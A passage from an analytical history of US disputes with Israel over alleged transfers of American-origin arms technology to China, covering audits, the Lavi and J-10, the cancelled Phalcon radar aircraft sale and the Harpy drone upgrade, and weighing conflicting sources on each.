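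The main dispute is over how reliable the intelligence was. According to Clarke, virtually every policy and intelligence official who followed the subject agreed that the evidence was reliable, and William Webster, then CIA director, said so in a 1990 letter. *Israeli Arms Transfers*, an April 1992 opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, cites an interagency review of much the same material which found that "almost all" of the reports were not credible. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The reviewers may have used different standards, or, as Emerson suspected, officials may have judged the reports by what they already thought of Israel. A congressional source told JTA that after a classified briefing, House members felt that Funk lacked corroborating evidence and that any unauthorized sales seemed to involve things like "screws, nuts and bolts".

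Funk wanted Richard Clarke (not Duncan Clarke), the assistant secretary who ran the bureau, to be disciplined. In his defence, Clarke pointed out that the bureau had held up licences, negotiated agreements with Israel and explained the rules to Israeli exporters. In its written reply in the annex, the bureau argued that its job was "to analyze and investigate" intelligence reports, not to react to them automatically. The department's legal adviser's office also opposed disciplining Clarke, arguing that nothing had required him to take the actions he had failed to take.

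This was partly a legal disagreement about when the duty to inform Congress begins. Funk thought credible intelligence was enough, and the wording of the Arms Export Control Act favours him. The bureau wanted to confirm the intelligence first, as State Department officials still usually do. But its caution was harder to defend because it did almost no checks and so was unlikely to confirm much.

The State Department did send Congress 17 reports of unauthorized transfer or use between 1975 and 1993, seven of them about Israel, according to officials who spoke to Duncan Clarke. Soon after the audit, the press revealed that Saudi Arabia had passed on American arms. Israel's supporters complained that this got far less attention than the allegations against Israel, according to JTA's *U.S. Denies Giving Saudis the OK to Transfer Weapons to Iraq, Syria*. A State Department spokesman said the department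 had promptly notified Congress of all three Saudi cases. Funk had accused it of failing to do so with Israel.

On the public record, the audit is good evidence that the State Department neglected its own checks, but weaker evidence about what Israel had passed on, since it named no weapon or buyer.

### The Arrow audit of 1993

GAO raised a similar concern in 1993 about the Arrow, an Israeli missile for shooting down ballistic missiles. The United States was paying for much of its development and supplying some of its technology. Senator Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee and criticized the funding, had asked GAO for the audit in March 1992, the same month as the Patriot leak.

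The GAO report mainly covered the cost of the project and how well the US monitored it. It concluded that the US government had "exercised inadequate control over the technology and funds" it supplied, according to JTA. Clarke adds that GAO found no agency had "monitored or verified" that Israel was keeping its promise not to pass the technology on. The unclassified version said little about whether a transfer had happened. A classified version apparently discussed Israel's record of unauthorized sales.

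Israel replied much more specifically than it had to the Funk audit. Its Defense Ministry said that it had "neither diverted nor transferred any U.S. technology" or information from the programme to any third party. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin promised that Israel would keep its commitments under American law. In March 1992, the Los Angeles Times (1992) had already reported evidence that Israel moved Arrow technology into its own Jericho II ballistic missile and then shared it with South Africa, and that Baker had overruled officials who wanted sanctions. GAO's public findings did not settle whether Israel had done so. If nobody had been monitoring the technology, Washington would struggle to prove a diversion, and Israel would have little independent evidence to defend itself.

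### American money and parts in the Lavi

Around 1980, the state-owned company Israel Aircraft Industries began work on the Lavi, planned as a small single-engine fighter for attacking ground targets. American support started in 1983 and totalled $1.5 billion, according to Clarke. The Pentagon strongly opposed the programme, partly because it feared that Israel would re-export the technology.

American companies did much of the work on the Lavi. Pratt & Whitney supplied the PW1120 engine, Grumman developed the composite wing and tail, and Lear Siegler worked on the flight-control system. The overall design and much of the electronics were Israeli. The first prototype flew on December 31, 1986. In August 1987 the Israeli cabinet cancelled the aircraft by a single vote, mainly because of its cost. Israel was left with prototypes, test data and many engineers who needed other work.

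China was designing a new fighter at about the same time. Its Chengdu aircraft company had begun the project in the mid-1980s, and the aircraft first flew in 1998. China calls it the J-10, but American documents of the 1990s usually call it the F-10.

### Did the Lavi help China build the J-10?

The allegation combines three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it:

- Israeli companies helped China to develop the J-10.
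- Their help included designs or data from the Lavi.
- Some of those designs or data were American, and Washington had not agreed to the transfer.

The evidence that Israel helped China is fairly good. In testimony the CIA released in October 1993, its director, James Woolsey, said that Israel had assisted China with its next generation of fighters, air-to-air missiles and tanks. A House select committee under Christopher Cox, which investigated China's acquisition of American technology, reported in 1999 that Israel had helped with the F-10. The Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal*, from the same year, lists the J-10 among joint military projects in a relationship that went back to 1979. These sources may well depend on the same intelligence. But David Ivri, the director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, conceded part of the point when he told the Associated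 Press, in an interview that Clarke quotes, that Israel had sold China "some technology on aircraft".

It is less certain that any of this came from the Lavi. In public surveys of threats to naval aviation in the later 1990s, the US Office of Naval Intelligence said that the J-10 drew on the Lavi, with direct help from Israel and Russia and indirect access to American technology. In 2008 Jane's, the defence publisher, reported that Russian engineers who had worked on the J-10 also believed it had benefited from the Lavi. Their work on the project makes them better witnesses than most, but they could have been inferring the link from the design, and Russia competes with China to sell fighters. The J-10's chief designer, Song Wencong, called the idea of a copy laughable and said that the shape came from the J-9, a Chinese fighter project that never reached production.

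The public evidence for a diversion of American technology is weakest of all. The US government made its concern public in early 1995. Ivri conceded that some Israeli companies might not have "clean hands", but he did not admit that Israel had broken its promises. No government has publicly identified a drawing, component or software that went from an American firm to the Lavi and then to Chengdu. Sameer Suryakant Patil states flatly in an article published by the Middle East Institute, New Delhi, that the J-10 "is modelled on" the Lavi, but he gives no evidence.

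### What the resemblance can prove

The two aircraft look strikingly similar in side-by-side photographs. Both have one engine, one tail fin, an air intake under the fuselage, a triangular main wing, and canards, which are small wings near the nose.

The two airframes clearly differ, however. The J-10 is a metre or two longer than the Lavi, has a wider wingspan and is considerably heavier. Its intake is rectangular, with movable surfaces that adjust the airflow at high speed, while the Lavi had a simpler rounded intake like the American F-16's. The canard layout was also popular with other designers. Sweden's Gripen, France's Rafale and the Eurofighter Typhoon all use versions of it, and anyone designing an agile aircraft of this size has reason to choose something similar. Chinese engineers could also have seen the Lavi's outline in published photographs.

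But the differences do not rule out help. Engineers who had the Lavi's wind-tunnel data could have used it to design a larger aircraft, and that might have saved them years. A fighter of this kind is deliberately unstable, so a computer has to adjust its control surfaces continually to keep it flying, and the software takes a long time to write and test. If the Lavi contributed something valuable to the J-10, it was probably this sort of knowledge. The J-10's outline can't show whether that happened, or whether the knowledge was Israeli or American.

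Several important parts of the J-10 came from Russia or China rather than Israel. The early production aircraft used a Russian engine, the AL-31FN, which is much more powerful than the Lavi's American engine and probably explains some of the difference in size between the two aircraft. Later versions have a Chinese engine, and the radar on production aircraft is also Chinese. Russian specialists advised on the aerodynamics. The clearest Israeli connection is the PL-8, China's version of the Israeli Python-3 missile, which the J-10 can carry. China began making that missile long before the J-10 flew, so it isn't evidence about whether China received Lavi technology.

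Israelis probably helped with the J-10, and some experience from the Lavi probably went into it. To the extent that this was Israel's own engineering, it was derived technology, and American law gave Washington little control over it. American funding alone does not make a design US-origin technology. Sending Grumman's wing data or Lear Siegler's control software to Chengdu would have been an unauthorized retransfer of US technical data. That may have happened, but the public evidence does not show it.

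### What the CIA's sales estimate measures

The CIA estimated that Israel sold China about $3 billion in arms and military technology from 1983 to 1993. Writers usually cite the figure secondhand. Patil's article, for example, takes it from a July 2000 Asia Times report. In that period, the State Department called China the biggest customer for Israeli arms.

The $3 billion sales total does not measure how much American technology Israel diverted. The sales included tank guns, night-vision equipment and aircraft systems, and an Israeli gun with no American content would add to the total just as a missile full of American parts would. The price of a deal is also a poor guide to the technology in it. If Israel sold China $200 million worth of its own tank guns and someone also passed on a set of American radar drawings for $1 million, the drawings would be the only diverted technology but only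 about half a percent of the combined value. Drawings swapped for something else, as in the alleged Patriot deal, might not appear in the sales total at all.

Woolsey's testimony has the same limitation. He said that China was looking to Israel for technologies that American and other Western firms were "unwilling to provide", but an Israeli product could meet that need without containing anything American. Until it imposed its embargo in 1989, the United States also sold China some military equipment itself and agreed to modernize the electronics of Chinese fighters.

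### Duncan Clarke's case and the replies

The fullest public case against Israel is a 1995 article by Duncan Clarke, a professor of international relations at American University. He accepted that other countries had also evaded American controls, but argued that Israel did so more often and with more sensitive technology. He wrote that Israel's government generally approved the transfers, while in most other countries the violator was a company acting on its own. He thought Israel had strong reasons to do it, because its largest defence company relied on exports for 80 percent of its revenue and officials in Washington were afraid to confront Israel because of its support in Congress.

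Clarke drew on government audits and press reports, but many of his specific charges rest on officials he does not name. He admitted that physical evidence was rare and argued that diplomacy doesn't require the same standard of proof as a criminal trial. A lower standard is reasonable for a government deciding whether to delay a licence, but less helpful to an outsider who has to decide which officials to believe.

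No direct reply to the article has become well known. But many of the charges had already appeared in the press in 1992, when Emerson answered them, also largely from unnamed officials. The two disagree about several weapons:

- **Python-3.** Clarke calls this air-to-air missile an adaptation of the American AIM-9L Sidewinder and says that Israel sold it to China without permission. An Israeli defence journalist, Ze'ev Schiff, told Emerson that the first sale to China came before Israel had received the AIM-9L. Israel said that it made a separate export version without American parts. It would not tell Washington where the substitutes came from, because it feared that the United States would try to block the suppliers.
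- **Mapatz.** In Clarke's view this anti-tank missile is a close copy of the American TOW-2. Emerson points out that a laser guides the Mapatz, while the TOW receives its commands through a wire. That is a major difference, although Israel could still have copied other parts.
- **Popeye.** Clarke repeats a claim that this air-to-ground missile was up to 99 percent American and a clone of a Martin Marietta weapon, the HAVE NAP. US Air Force and Pentagon officials told Emerson that Israel had developed the missile and the Air Force had bought it. Emerson is right about this one, since HAVE NAP was the American name for the Popeye.
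- **Cluster bombs.** Clarke reports that US intelligence acquired an American-origin cluster bomb that Israel had sent to Ethiopia. This is one of his few pieces of physical evidence. Defense Department officials told Emerson that Ethiopia's bombs had come from a Chilean manufacturer.

Clarke's other physical evidence is the American thermal sights that US forces found on Chinese-made Iraqi tanks after the 1991 Gulf War. He says both Israel and a Dutch company, Delft, had sold such sights without authorization to China and other buyers. If both did, finding a sight on a tank doesn't show which of them sold it.

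The two sides disagreed about what counts as American technology. Israeli officials usually argued that Israel had changed and improved American technology so much that the product was its own. Clarke replied that American controls apply if any part of a product, or the technology it derives from, came from the United States. His argument is strong where Israel took apart an American missile or worked from American drawings, because it had accepted restrictions on both. But his rule goes well beyond what those agreements clearly covered if it is applied to everything Israeli engineers had learned from 25 years of joint work. Menachem Maron, a former director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, told JTA that when Washington refused export licences for ordinary American components, "we simply replaced the American items with our own local production".

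## The Phalcon radar aircraft, 1996–2002

The Patriot and Lavi allegations rested largely on secret intelligence, but Israel openly acknowledged its contract to sell China the Phalcon, an advanced radar aircraft. American officials came to accept that Israel had developed the radar itself, which left Washington with no legal means of stopping the sale. Washington stopped the sale anyway, mainly by putting Israel's aid at risk, and China never received the finished aircraft.

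### What a radar aircraft adds

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on the ground can't see much beyond the horizon. With its antenna 20 metres up, it can detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres only when the aircraft comes within about 60 kilometres. Raising the antenna to 9,000 metres extends that limit to about 430 kilometres. An airborne early-warning aircraft carries a powerful radar to that height, along with operators who can direct fighters towards whatever the radar detects.

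The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so low-flying aircraft could cross much of it unseen by radars on the Chinese coast. A radar aircraft circling over the mainland could detect aircraft across the whole strait and in much of the airspace around Taiwan, but China had none. Taiwan already had four American-made Hawkeyes, smaller aircraft of the same kind, and expected two more in 2004, according to *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* (Boese, 2000).

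Elta, a subsidiary of the state-owned Israel Aircraft Industries, developed the Phalcon. It could follow targets up to 250 miles away and collect radio and radar signals. By one account, it could follow 60 aircraft and ships at once. American officials worried about their own forces as well as Taiwan's. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) reports that they argued the aircraft could increase American casualties if the United States joined a war over the Taiwan Strait.

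A single Phalcon would have helped China less than this suggests. It would have spent much of its time on the ground, and China would have had to train new crews and rely on Israel for maintenance, as the Arms Control Association pointed out at the time.

### What China ordered

The negotiations apparently began around 1994, when Yitzhak Rabin was prime minister. Kumaraswamy, an Indian scholar of Israeli foreign policy, dates the formal agreement to July 1996, under Benjamin Netanyahu. Most accounts also give 1996, but Flight International gave 1995, and the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *The Phalcon Sale to China* (2002) says Netanyahu finalized the deal in Beijing in 1998. These dates may refer to different stages of the same negotiation.

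Each aircraft cost about $250 million. China's firm commitment was probably smaller than the billion dollars that writers often cite, which assumes four aircraft. In April 2000 Prime Minister Ehud Barak said that Israel had signed a contract for one plane, according to The Washington Times (2000). The Moscow Times' *U.S. House to Israelis* describes one aircraft with options for seven more, worth up to $2 billion in all. The Arms Control Association counted four in the initial contract but reported that China might postpone the other three to save money and see how the first performed.

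The radar was to go on a Russian Ilyushin-76 transport, and Netanyahu persuaded Moscow to take part in March 1997. The first aircraft landed in Israel on October 25, 1999, and the dispute became public within about three weeks.

### Whether the radar was American

American officials gave three different answers in three days. On November 10, an unnamed Pentagon official said the United States had shared so much weaponry with Israel that it was hard to separate out American military technology, according to a press summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 November, 1999* (1999).

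When a reporter asked about the sale the next day, President Clinton replied that Washington raised the matter whenever a friendly country sold sophisticated equipment that "might be American in origin" in breach of the terms of its supply (Clinton 1999, *Remarks on Education Appropriations and an Exchange With Reporters*). He stopped short of alleging an unauthorized retransfer, adding that "the facts are in dispute" and that it would be inaccurate to say the government knew such a transfer had happened.

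On November 12, State Department spokesman James Rubin said the government had "no reason to believe" that the radar contained any US-controlled technology, and that American law therefore could not prohibit the sale. Boese reported that by the following May, US officials believed Israel's consistent claim that the deal involved no American technology. According to The Moscow Times, Israel had notified Washington in 1996 that the Phalcon contained no protected US technology, and the Pentagon had never challenged this. "Never" may be too strong, given the official's remark in November, though he named no American component.

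Rubin's legal conclusion seems right, because neither the arms law nor the Commerce Department's rules covered a radar without controlled US technology. Unlike the Kfir fighters that Washington had blocked in 1977, which had an American-designed engine, the Phalcon had a Russian airframe. Even if the Pentagon official was right, the radar would at most be derived technology, which American law hardly controls. On the public evidence, delivery to China would not have been onward diversion, because China would have received nothing that the United States had supplied.

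The main American objection applied wherever the technology came from. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *Press conference with Secretary Cohen and Prime Minister Barak in Jerusalem* (2000), Defense Secretary William Cohen said that the United States opposed selling China "this type of technology" because it might change the balance in the region when tension with Taiwan was high. A week later, Boese reports, Cohen added that the technology could reach Israel's rivals in the Middle East through China. That would have been a diversion of Israeli technology, so Israel also had a reason to doubt the sale.

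### The complaint that Washington spoke too late

Many Israelis thought the Americans had changed the rules after the plane arrived. Kumaraswamy quotes an Israeli China specialist who wrote that Washington knew about the deal by 1996 but "kept quiet" until the aircraft landed. Evron reports that Israel claimed to have received American approval in advance.

American officials agreed that Israel had informed them in June 1996, but said they had objected through diplomatic and military channels ever since. A National Security Council spokesperson told Boese that the administration had raised the issue "regularly and repeatedly". Neither government published the messages that would confirm or refute this.

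In the Jerusalem Center's paper, the political scientist Jonathan Adelman gives a version somewhere between the two. He says that Washington neither formally approved the sale nor objected in the early years, when Clinton was seeking better relations with China. Relations worsened in 1999, after an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and allegations of Chinese espionage angered Congress. Washington stopped tolerating the Phalcon sale at about the same time.

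It is plausible that American officials expressed some concern in private from 1996 but did not insist on cancellation until 1999. If so, Israel had grounds to complain about mixed signals, especially since Rubin was still playing down the sale after the White House had raised it. The claim that Washington approved the sale is weaker. According to The Moscow Times, Israel's 1996 notice was about what the radar contained, and not challenging that notice did not amount to agreeing to the sale.

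Some Israelis also suspected Washington of commercial motives. According to The Moscow Times, they pointed out that the White House had made exceptions to the 1989 ban on military sales to China for about $300 million of satellite and encryption exports. It had also filled $36 million in earlier Chinese orders, including radars for locating artillery. Their suspicions grew when Washington asked to hear about all planned exports of Israeli-made defence equipment, not only those containing American systems. An Israeli industry source told FlightGlobal that this was unreasonable because Israeli and American firms often competed for the same customers.

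But the commercial explanation is weak for this contract. American companies could not have taken over the order, because the 1989 ban stopped them from selling radar aircraft to China. Israel's competitors for it were British and French. Washington might still have wanted to weaken an Israeli rival in other markets, but Moshe Keret, the president of Israel Aircraft Industries, said it had not objected when Israel sold a Phalcon to Chile.

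### From Cohen's visit to Sharon's letter

Cohen came to Jerusalem on April 3, 2000. Barak told reporters that he was aware of American sensitivity about China but also of "our commitments in the contracts that we signed".

Members of Congress were blunter than Cohen. On April 6 Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, and four other senior senators wrote to Barak about Israel's military cooperation with China (Boese 2000, *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal*). They implied that the sale could cost Israel a multibillion-dollar aid package then under discussion as part of a possible peace with Syria. Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee on foreign aid, proposed withholding $250 million, the price of one Phalcon, unless the Pentagon certified that the deal did not threaten US security.

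The administration did not openly support him. Rubin said on April 10 that aid and the radar should stay separate. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Plans to Punish Israel for China Sales*, suggested that Israel was more likely to lose access to specific technology programmes than to lose general support.

Barak met Clinton on April 11. Two days later he held a joint press conference in Israel with Jiang Zemin, the first Chinese head of state to visit, and twice answered questions about the Phalcon that reporters had asked Jiang. Evron writes that Barak indicated to Jiang that Israel would complete the deal, which made the later reversal a personal insult as well as a broken contract.

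Israelis were also divided. Defence officials argued that cancelling the deal would scare off future customers. But the Jerusalem Post wrote that it would be "foolhardy" to harm the American position in Asia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Put on Defensive Over Its Planned Military Deal With China*. Gerald Steinberg, an Israeli arms expert, told the Times that many Israelis could see themselves in Taiwan's position.

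On July 11, the first day of the Israeli-Palestinian peace summit that Clinton hosted at Camp David, Barak told him that Israel would not complete the deal. Israel announced the decision the next day. Callahan dropped his measure, which the House was about to consider, when the Israeli ambassador told him the news. China's foreign ministry said that Israel should honour the deal and that no other country should interfere.

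Barak's spokesman had said that Israel would "continue to look for ways" to carry out the deal if circumstances changed. The Bush administration rejected the idea of reviving the deal when Israeli officials raised it, and in July 2001 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon wrote to Jiang that Israel would not reconsider, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China*. A spokesman for Israel's defence ministry still called the American opposition a "mistake".

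In August 2000 the two governments began talks that reportedly covered American vetting of Israeli arms sales to China, India, Pakistan and Russia. Evron says that they set up ways to consult about China, but that Israel did not overhaul its export controls until after a later dispute over the Harpy drone.

### Why the pressure worked

Callahan's $250 million was about 9 percent of the $2.82 billion in aid that Clinton had requested for Israel. Israel was also seeking a security package of about $17 billion to accompany a peace with Syria, and later discussed a similar one for a peace with the Palestinians. David Makovsky, an analyst in Washington, said he had told Israelis that Americans couldn't understand why a country asking for $17 billion would refuse to give up $250 million.

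Israel Aircraft Industries, which was selling the Phalcon, also needed American aid. Israel could spend a quarter of its American military aid on arms made at home, and the company benefited most from this. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel Makes a Smart Retreat* put the military aid at $1.98 billion a year, so a quarter was about $500 million, or the price of two Phalcons. A serious cut in aid would have hurt the company more than losing the sale of one aircraft.

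American officials also knew exactly what they wanted to stop. The converted aircraft was parked behind a fence at Ben-Gurion Airport, and members of Congress could learn of it without a classified briefing. The Israeli state owned the seller, and Barak, who was both prime minister and defence minister, could order it to stop the sale. Technical drawings carried in an engineer's luggage would have been much harder to find or stop.

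The delivery date also helped the United States, because it left more than a year to stop the sale. According to the Los Angeles Times, the first Phalcon was due in October 2001. Once the aircraft had reached China, the United States could have punished Israel but not recovered the radar.

An Israeli official told Boese that the turning points were Cohen's visit and the growing opposition in Congress, which included longtime supporters of Israel. The coming House vote probably determined the timing, but Barak had another reason to yield, since he was about to ask Clinton at the summit for help with a peace agreement and for the money to make it safe for Israel.

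### What China had received

China had received neither the aircraft nor a working radar. Shortly before the cancellation, the plane was still at Ben-Gurion airport, and engineers had temporarily removed the radar pod for fine-tuning. Israel later sent the aircraft back without the Phalcon system.

What China had learned is less clear. The Cox committee's 1999 report, which described Israeli help with the J-10, also said that Israel had helped China develop an early-warning aircraft. The passage Kumaraswamy quotes gives no details, so the committee may have meant only the Phalcon contract. Later Chinese accounts say that Chinese engineers under the radar designer Wang Xiaomo worked with the foreign side on the project. They would have learned something about how to lay out such an aircraft and what it should be able to do. Nobody has publicly identified any radar design or software that Israel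 handed over before the cancellation.

### What Israel paid

In June 2002 the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (2002) reported that Israel had returned the plane and paid China about $350 million. Other reports give the same total but differ on how much China had already paid, how much it demanded, and whether the $350 million included a refund. The most complete figures come from the Jerusalem Center's paper, Globes' *Israel to pay China $350m compensation for cancelled Phalcon deal*, two reports in Flight International, and Cole (2002), in *Procurement*.

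| Source | Paid by China before cancellation | China's demand | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight International, 2000 | $80 million | not given | not given |
| Los Angeles Times, 2000 | $250 million | not given | not given |
| Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs | $200 million | $1–2 billion | $200 million refund plus $150 million, perhaps in satellites |
| Globes | $200 million | $1.2 billion | $350 million |
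| Flight International, 2002 | $200 million | $2 billion | $350 million |
| Cole | $200 million | $1 billion | $200 million refund plus $150 million in damages |

China most likely paid $200 million, then got it back with another $150 million in damages. If the $350 million had come on top of a refund, Israel would have paid $550 million, and none of these sources reports that. The $80 million may have been an earlier instalment. The Los Angeles Times' figure of $250 million equals the price of the whole aircraft, so the paper may have mistaken the price for the down payment.

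According to Globes, China's larger demands included compensation for military and operational damage as well as financial losses. Israel's penalty was probably a little over half the price of one aircraft, though the Israeli manufacturer also had to find another buyer for the radar.

### The sale to India

India became that buyer in March 2004, when Israel agreed to supply it with three Phalcon aircraft, also based on the Ilyushin-76. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had asked Israel to delay a possible deal but dropped its objections in 2002 as relations between India and Pakistan improved. Other accounts date American approval to 2003. While negotiating its compensation, China had also warned Israel not to sell the Phalcon to India.

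Washington had the same political influence over this sale that it had used over China, but this time it was willing to let the buyer have the aircraft. Its consent therefore does not show that the radar contained American parts. If Washington had mainly been worried about American secrets in the radar, it would have had reason to object to the sales to Chile and India as well.

### How long the cancellation delayed China

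In 2001 Israel's defence ministry predicted that China would buy a similar system from a country such as Russia or France, or build one itself. China developed its own, the KJ-2000. This large radar aircraft was based on the same Russian transport as the planned Chinese Phalcon and had a similar fixed dome with three flat radar arrays. It first flew in 2003 and entered service between about 2005 and 2007, depending on the account. Aviation writers widely report that the prototype used the airframe Israel had sent back.

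Delivery in October 2001, followed by a year or so of training, would have given China a usable Phalcon in 2002 or 2003, so the cancellation delayed China by roughly two to five years. The true delay may have been shorter, since the Phalcon could have been late. India's first one arrived in 2009, although Israel had planned to deliver it within three to four years of the 2004 agreement. However, the Chinese aircraft was much closer to completion when Barak stopped it.

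The delay could also have been longer than this comparison suggests. Chinese engineers already had their own project, but the cancellation probably brought it more money and urgency, so the KJ-2000 might have come later if China had received its Phalcon. But engineers with a finished Phalcon to take apart might have built their own version sooner. The outward resemblance between the two aircraft isn't enough to establish how much Israel contributed, and the same is true of the Lavi and the J-10.

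A few years' delay still had some value for the United States and Taiwan, which was expecting its two extra Hawkeyes in the same period. But the cancellation also gave up possible leverage over China, because a Chinese Phalcon would have needed Israeli maintenance, which Washington could have pressed Israel to withhold in a crisis. China built only a handful of KJ-2000s because it had few suitable Russian airframes, then fitted radars to its own transport aircraft. By the late 2010s, it had far more early-warning aircraft than Taiwan, most of them Chinese-built.

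## The Harpy drone, 1994–2007

Israel had already delivered the Harpy, an attack drone, to China by the time the United States stopped the Phalcon sale. Washington had not firmly objected when Israel sold the Harpy in the 1990s. The dispute began in 2004, after Israel took back some of the equipment for work that it called maintenance and the Pentagon called an upgrade. China did not get the upgrade, and Israel rewrote its export law under American pressure. As with the Phalcon, no one has publicly identified any American technology in the Harpy drones that Israel sold.

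### A drone that hunts radars

Israel Aircraft Industries designed the Harpy to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. A crew launches it from a vehicle well behind the front. It flies without a pilot to an assigned area and circles there until it detects a hostile radar, then dives into it and explodes. FlightGlobal gives its weight as 135 kilograms. According to UPI's *Israel's China-U.S. weapons dilemma* (2004), it can stay in the air for seven hours and fly 550 kilometres.

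The Harpy's endurance gives it an advantage over the anti-radar missiles that aircraft fire. A radar crew who expect such a missile can switch off their radar for a few minutes until it has passed. If a Harpy may be circling overhead, they have to keep the radar off for hours, and their own missiles are of little use in the meantime. A sensor that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off would remove this defence. American officials feared that Israel was about to give China such a sensor.

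### The original sale

Accounts date the sale anywhere from 1994 to 1999. Shichor's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005) says that Israel and China negotiated it in the mid-1990s and that Israel had reportedly sold about a hundred Harpies by 1999, for $55–70 million. Evron says they concluded the deal in 1998–1999. An unnamed source told UPI that China had bought only "a few tens". Even at $70 million, the whole fleet cost far less than one Phalcon.

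It is also unclear how far Washington agreed to the sale. Shichor says that Israel reported it and that Washington was upset but did not explicitly object. In Globes' *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal*, defence sources in Washington said that the United States had consented, though one said it did so reluctantly. But Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, reportedly told people close to him that Israel had neither reported the sale nor received approval for it.

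Feith took office in 2001, so he may not have known what Israel had told the Clinton administration. But the Pentagon is very unlikely to have first learned of the sale in 2004. In July 2002 the Washington Times reported that China had used several Harpies in a military exercise in Fujian province, opposite Taiwan. In June 2004 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, named the drones as a threat to command centres on Taiwan and to American forces in the region.

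Washington most likely knew about the sale in the 1990s and let it go ahead. The Israeli journalist Alex Fishman wrote that Israel took the lack of determined American objections to mean that "everything is permitted". That assumption was unwise, even if Israel did not need American permission.

### The assurance of January 2003

American pressure increased after the Fujian report. In early January 2003, Haaretz reported that Washington had asked Israel to stop all arms sales to China. Neither government confirmed this to the Arms Control Association (*Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S.*, 2003). An unnamed Israeli official said Israel had committed not to export anything that would harm American security, but suggested it would still sell China equipment that was easy to buy elsewhere. According to Shichor, sources at the Israeli embassy in Washington later described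 a broader commitment, saying Israel had suspended all negotiations on arms exports to China.

The difference mattered because Israel agreed later in 2003 to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts. Even a new contract for routine parts might have broken the broad promise, whereas whether it broke the narrow one depended on what the parts could do.

Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. By December the Pentagon had concluded that they were there for more than repair, and the dispute became public. Ze'ev Schiff (2004) reported in Haaretz that Washington was demanding that Israel not return the drones to China, although China already owned them. Schiff wrote of whole drones, while Shichor and UPI wrote of components.

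### Maintenance or upgrade

Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's Defense Ministry, told a parliamentary committee on December 29, 2004, that the matter was "about spare parts, nothing beyond that". An Israeli defense analyst told Globes that the parts were few, small and unimportant.

Other Israeli officials undermined this account. One told UPI that the contract with China covered both maintenance and upgrading, and that Israel was simply honouring it. In March 2005 the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, hinted that Israel might have to give up the work. "When it's all over, we'll know what the fate of the upgrade will be," he said, according to Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005). He called the work an upgrade, although he would have had every reason to call it maintenance if he believed it was only that. The same article said Israel would probably have to compensate China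 for not carrying out the upgrade.

There is therefore good evidence that Israel had agreed to some kind of upgrade, but much less certainty about what it included. The claim about a sensor that could find silent radars comes from unnamed American officials, and Shichor says only that the work "may have included" it. Neither government has published a description of the parts. Some press reports were confused. DefenceTalk, for example, wrote that the new parts would let the drones attack anti-aircraft radars, which the original Harpy was already designed to do.

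### Whose technology it was

The evidence favours Israel's claim that the original Harpy contained no American technology. An Israeli official told UPI that there was "nothing American" in the drones. Israeli officials had an obvious interest in saying this, but Shichor, who is an Israeli scholar of East Asia, and the Middle East Institute's *Sino-Israeli Security Relations* say the same. No American official publicly named a component that contradicted them. At most, the Harpy contained technology derived from American technology.

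The United States objected mainly to the upgrade. According to FlightGlobal, US officials argued that Israel had improved the drones with new technology the United States had shared. American defence officials made a similar claim in the Mail & Guardian's *Israel scraps arms deal with China* (2005). If they were right, and the technology had come with the usual restrictions, delivery would have been an unauthorized retransfer. But they gave no details, and the public evidence is weak.

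Shichor describes a slightly different worry, that results of joint American and Israeli work on an even more advanced model might leak to China. This is easier to believe because the two defence establishments worked together so closely. But this worry concerned future leaks, and it does not show that the parts waiting in Israel contained anything American.

JTA's *Israel-U.S. Dispute on Arms Sale to China Threatens to Snowball* reports a broader argument that Israeli technology owed so much to cooperation with the United States that calling it Israeli was disingenuous. Duncan Clarke had made much the same argument in the 1990s. This argument gave Washington some reason to expect restraint from Israel, but no legal right to stop a sale.

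### Failure to notify or deception

If the Harpy contained no American technology, any duty to tell Washington about the upgrade came from political understandings, not US export law. After the Phalcon dispute, the two governments had agreed to consult about arms sales to China. The Bush administration claimed that the new Harpy work broke that agreement, according to The Forward's *Spat Over Sales of Weapons Chilling Ties*. Israel regarded the work as part of the original contract, which predated the agreement.

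The two sides could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether Israel had to report an upgrade. It also isn't clear how much Israel reported. Shichor writes that Israel "duly informed" Washington in 2003 of the plan to renew the spare parts. Globes, citing defence sources in Washington, says that Israel sold China spare parts without telling the Pentagon because it assumed that approval of the drones covered them. The two accounts could both be true if they refer to different shipments.

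The accusation of deception was largely about Yaron. Unnamed officials said Israelis had "lied to them", and a senior Pentagon official told the newspaper Yediot Aharonot, "We're fed up with your bluffs." Yediot's account of what Yaron said is less damning. In March 2004 the Pentagon asked him whether Israel had sold China more drones. He replied that it had supplied spare parts in 2002. When China asked for seven more kits in 2004, he ordered his staff not to deliver them because of American sensitivity.

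On this account, his answer could have been literally true, and the components that caused the dispute had probably not yet arrived. But Israel had agreed in 2003 to renew the stock of parts, and the newspaper does not report that he mentioned the agreement. A careful official who knew why the Pentagon was asking would have mentioned it.

Israel later apologized publicly and removed several senior defence officials, according to The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap*. Ephraim Sneh, a former deputy defence minister who was regularly briefed on defence, told the paper that Israel had made "a series of mistakes" but that its officials "did not cheat". After leaving office, Feith said that the dispute was about policy, not personalities, and declined to discuss whether he had asked for Yaron's removal. There is fairly good evidence that Israel failed to tell Washington enough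 about the upgrade. Deliberate deception remains possible but unproven, and outsiders cannot judge it without the messages between the two ministries, which neither has released.

### The pressure on Israel

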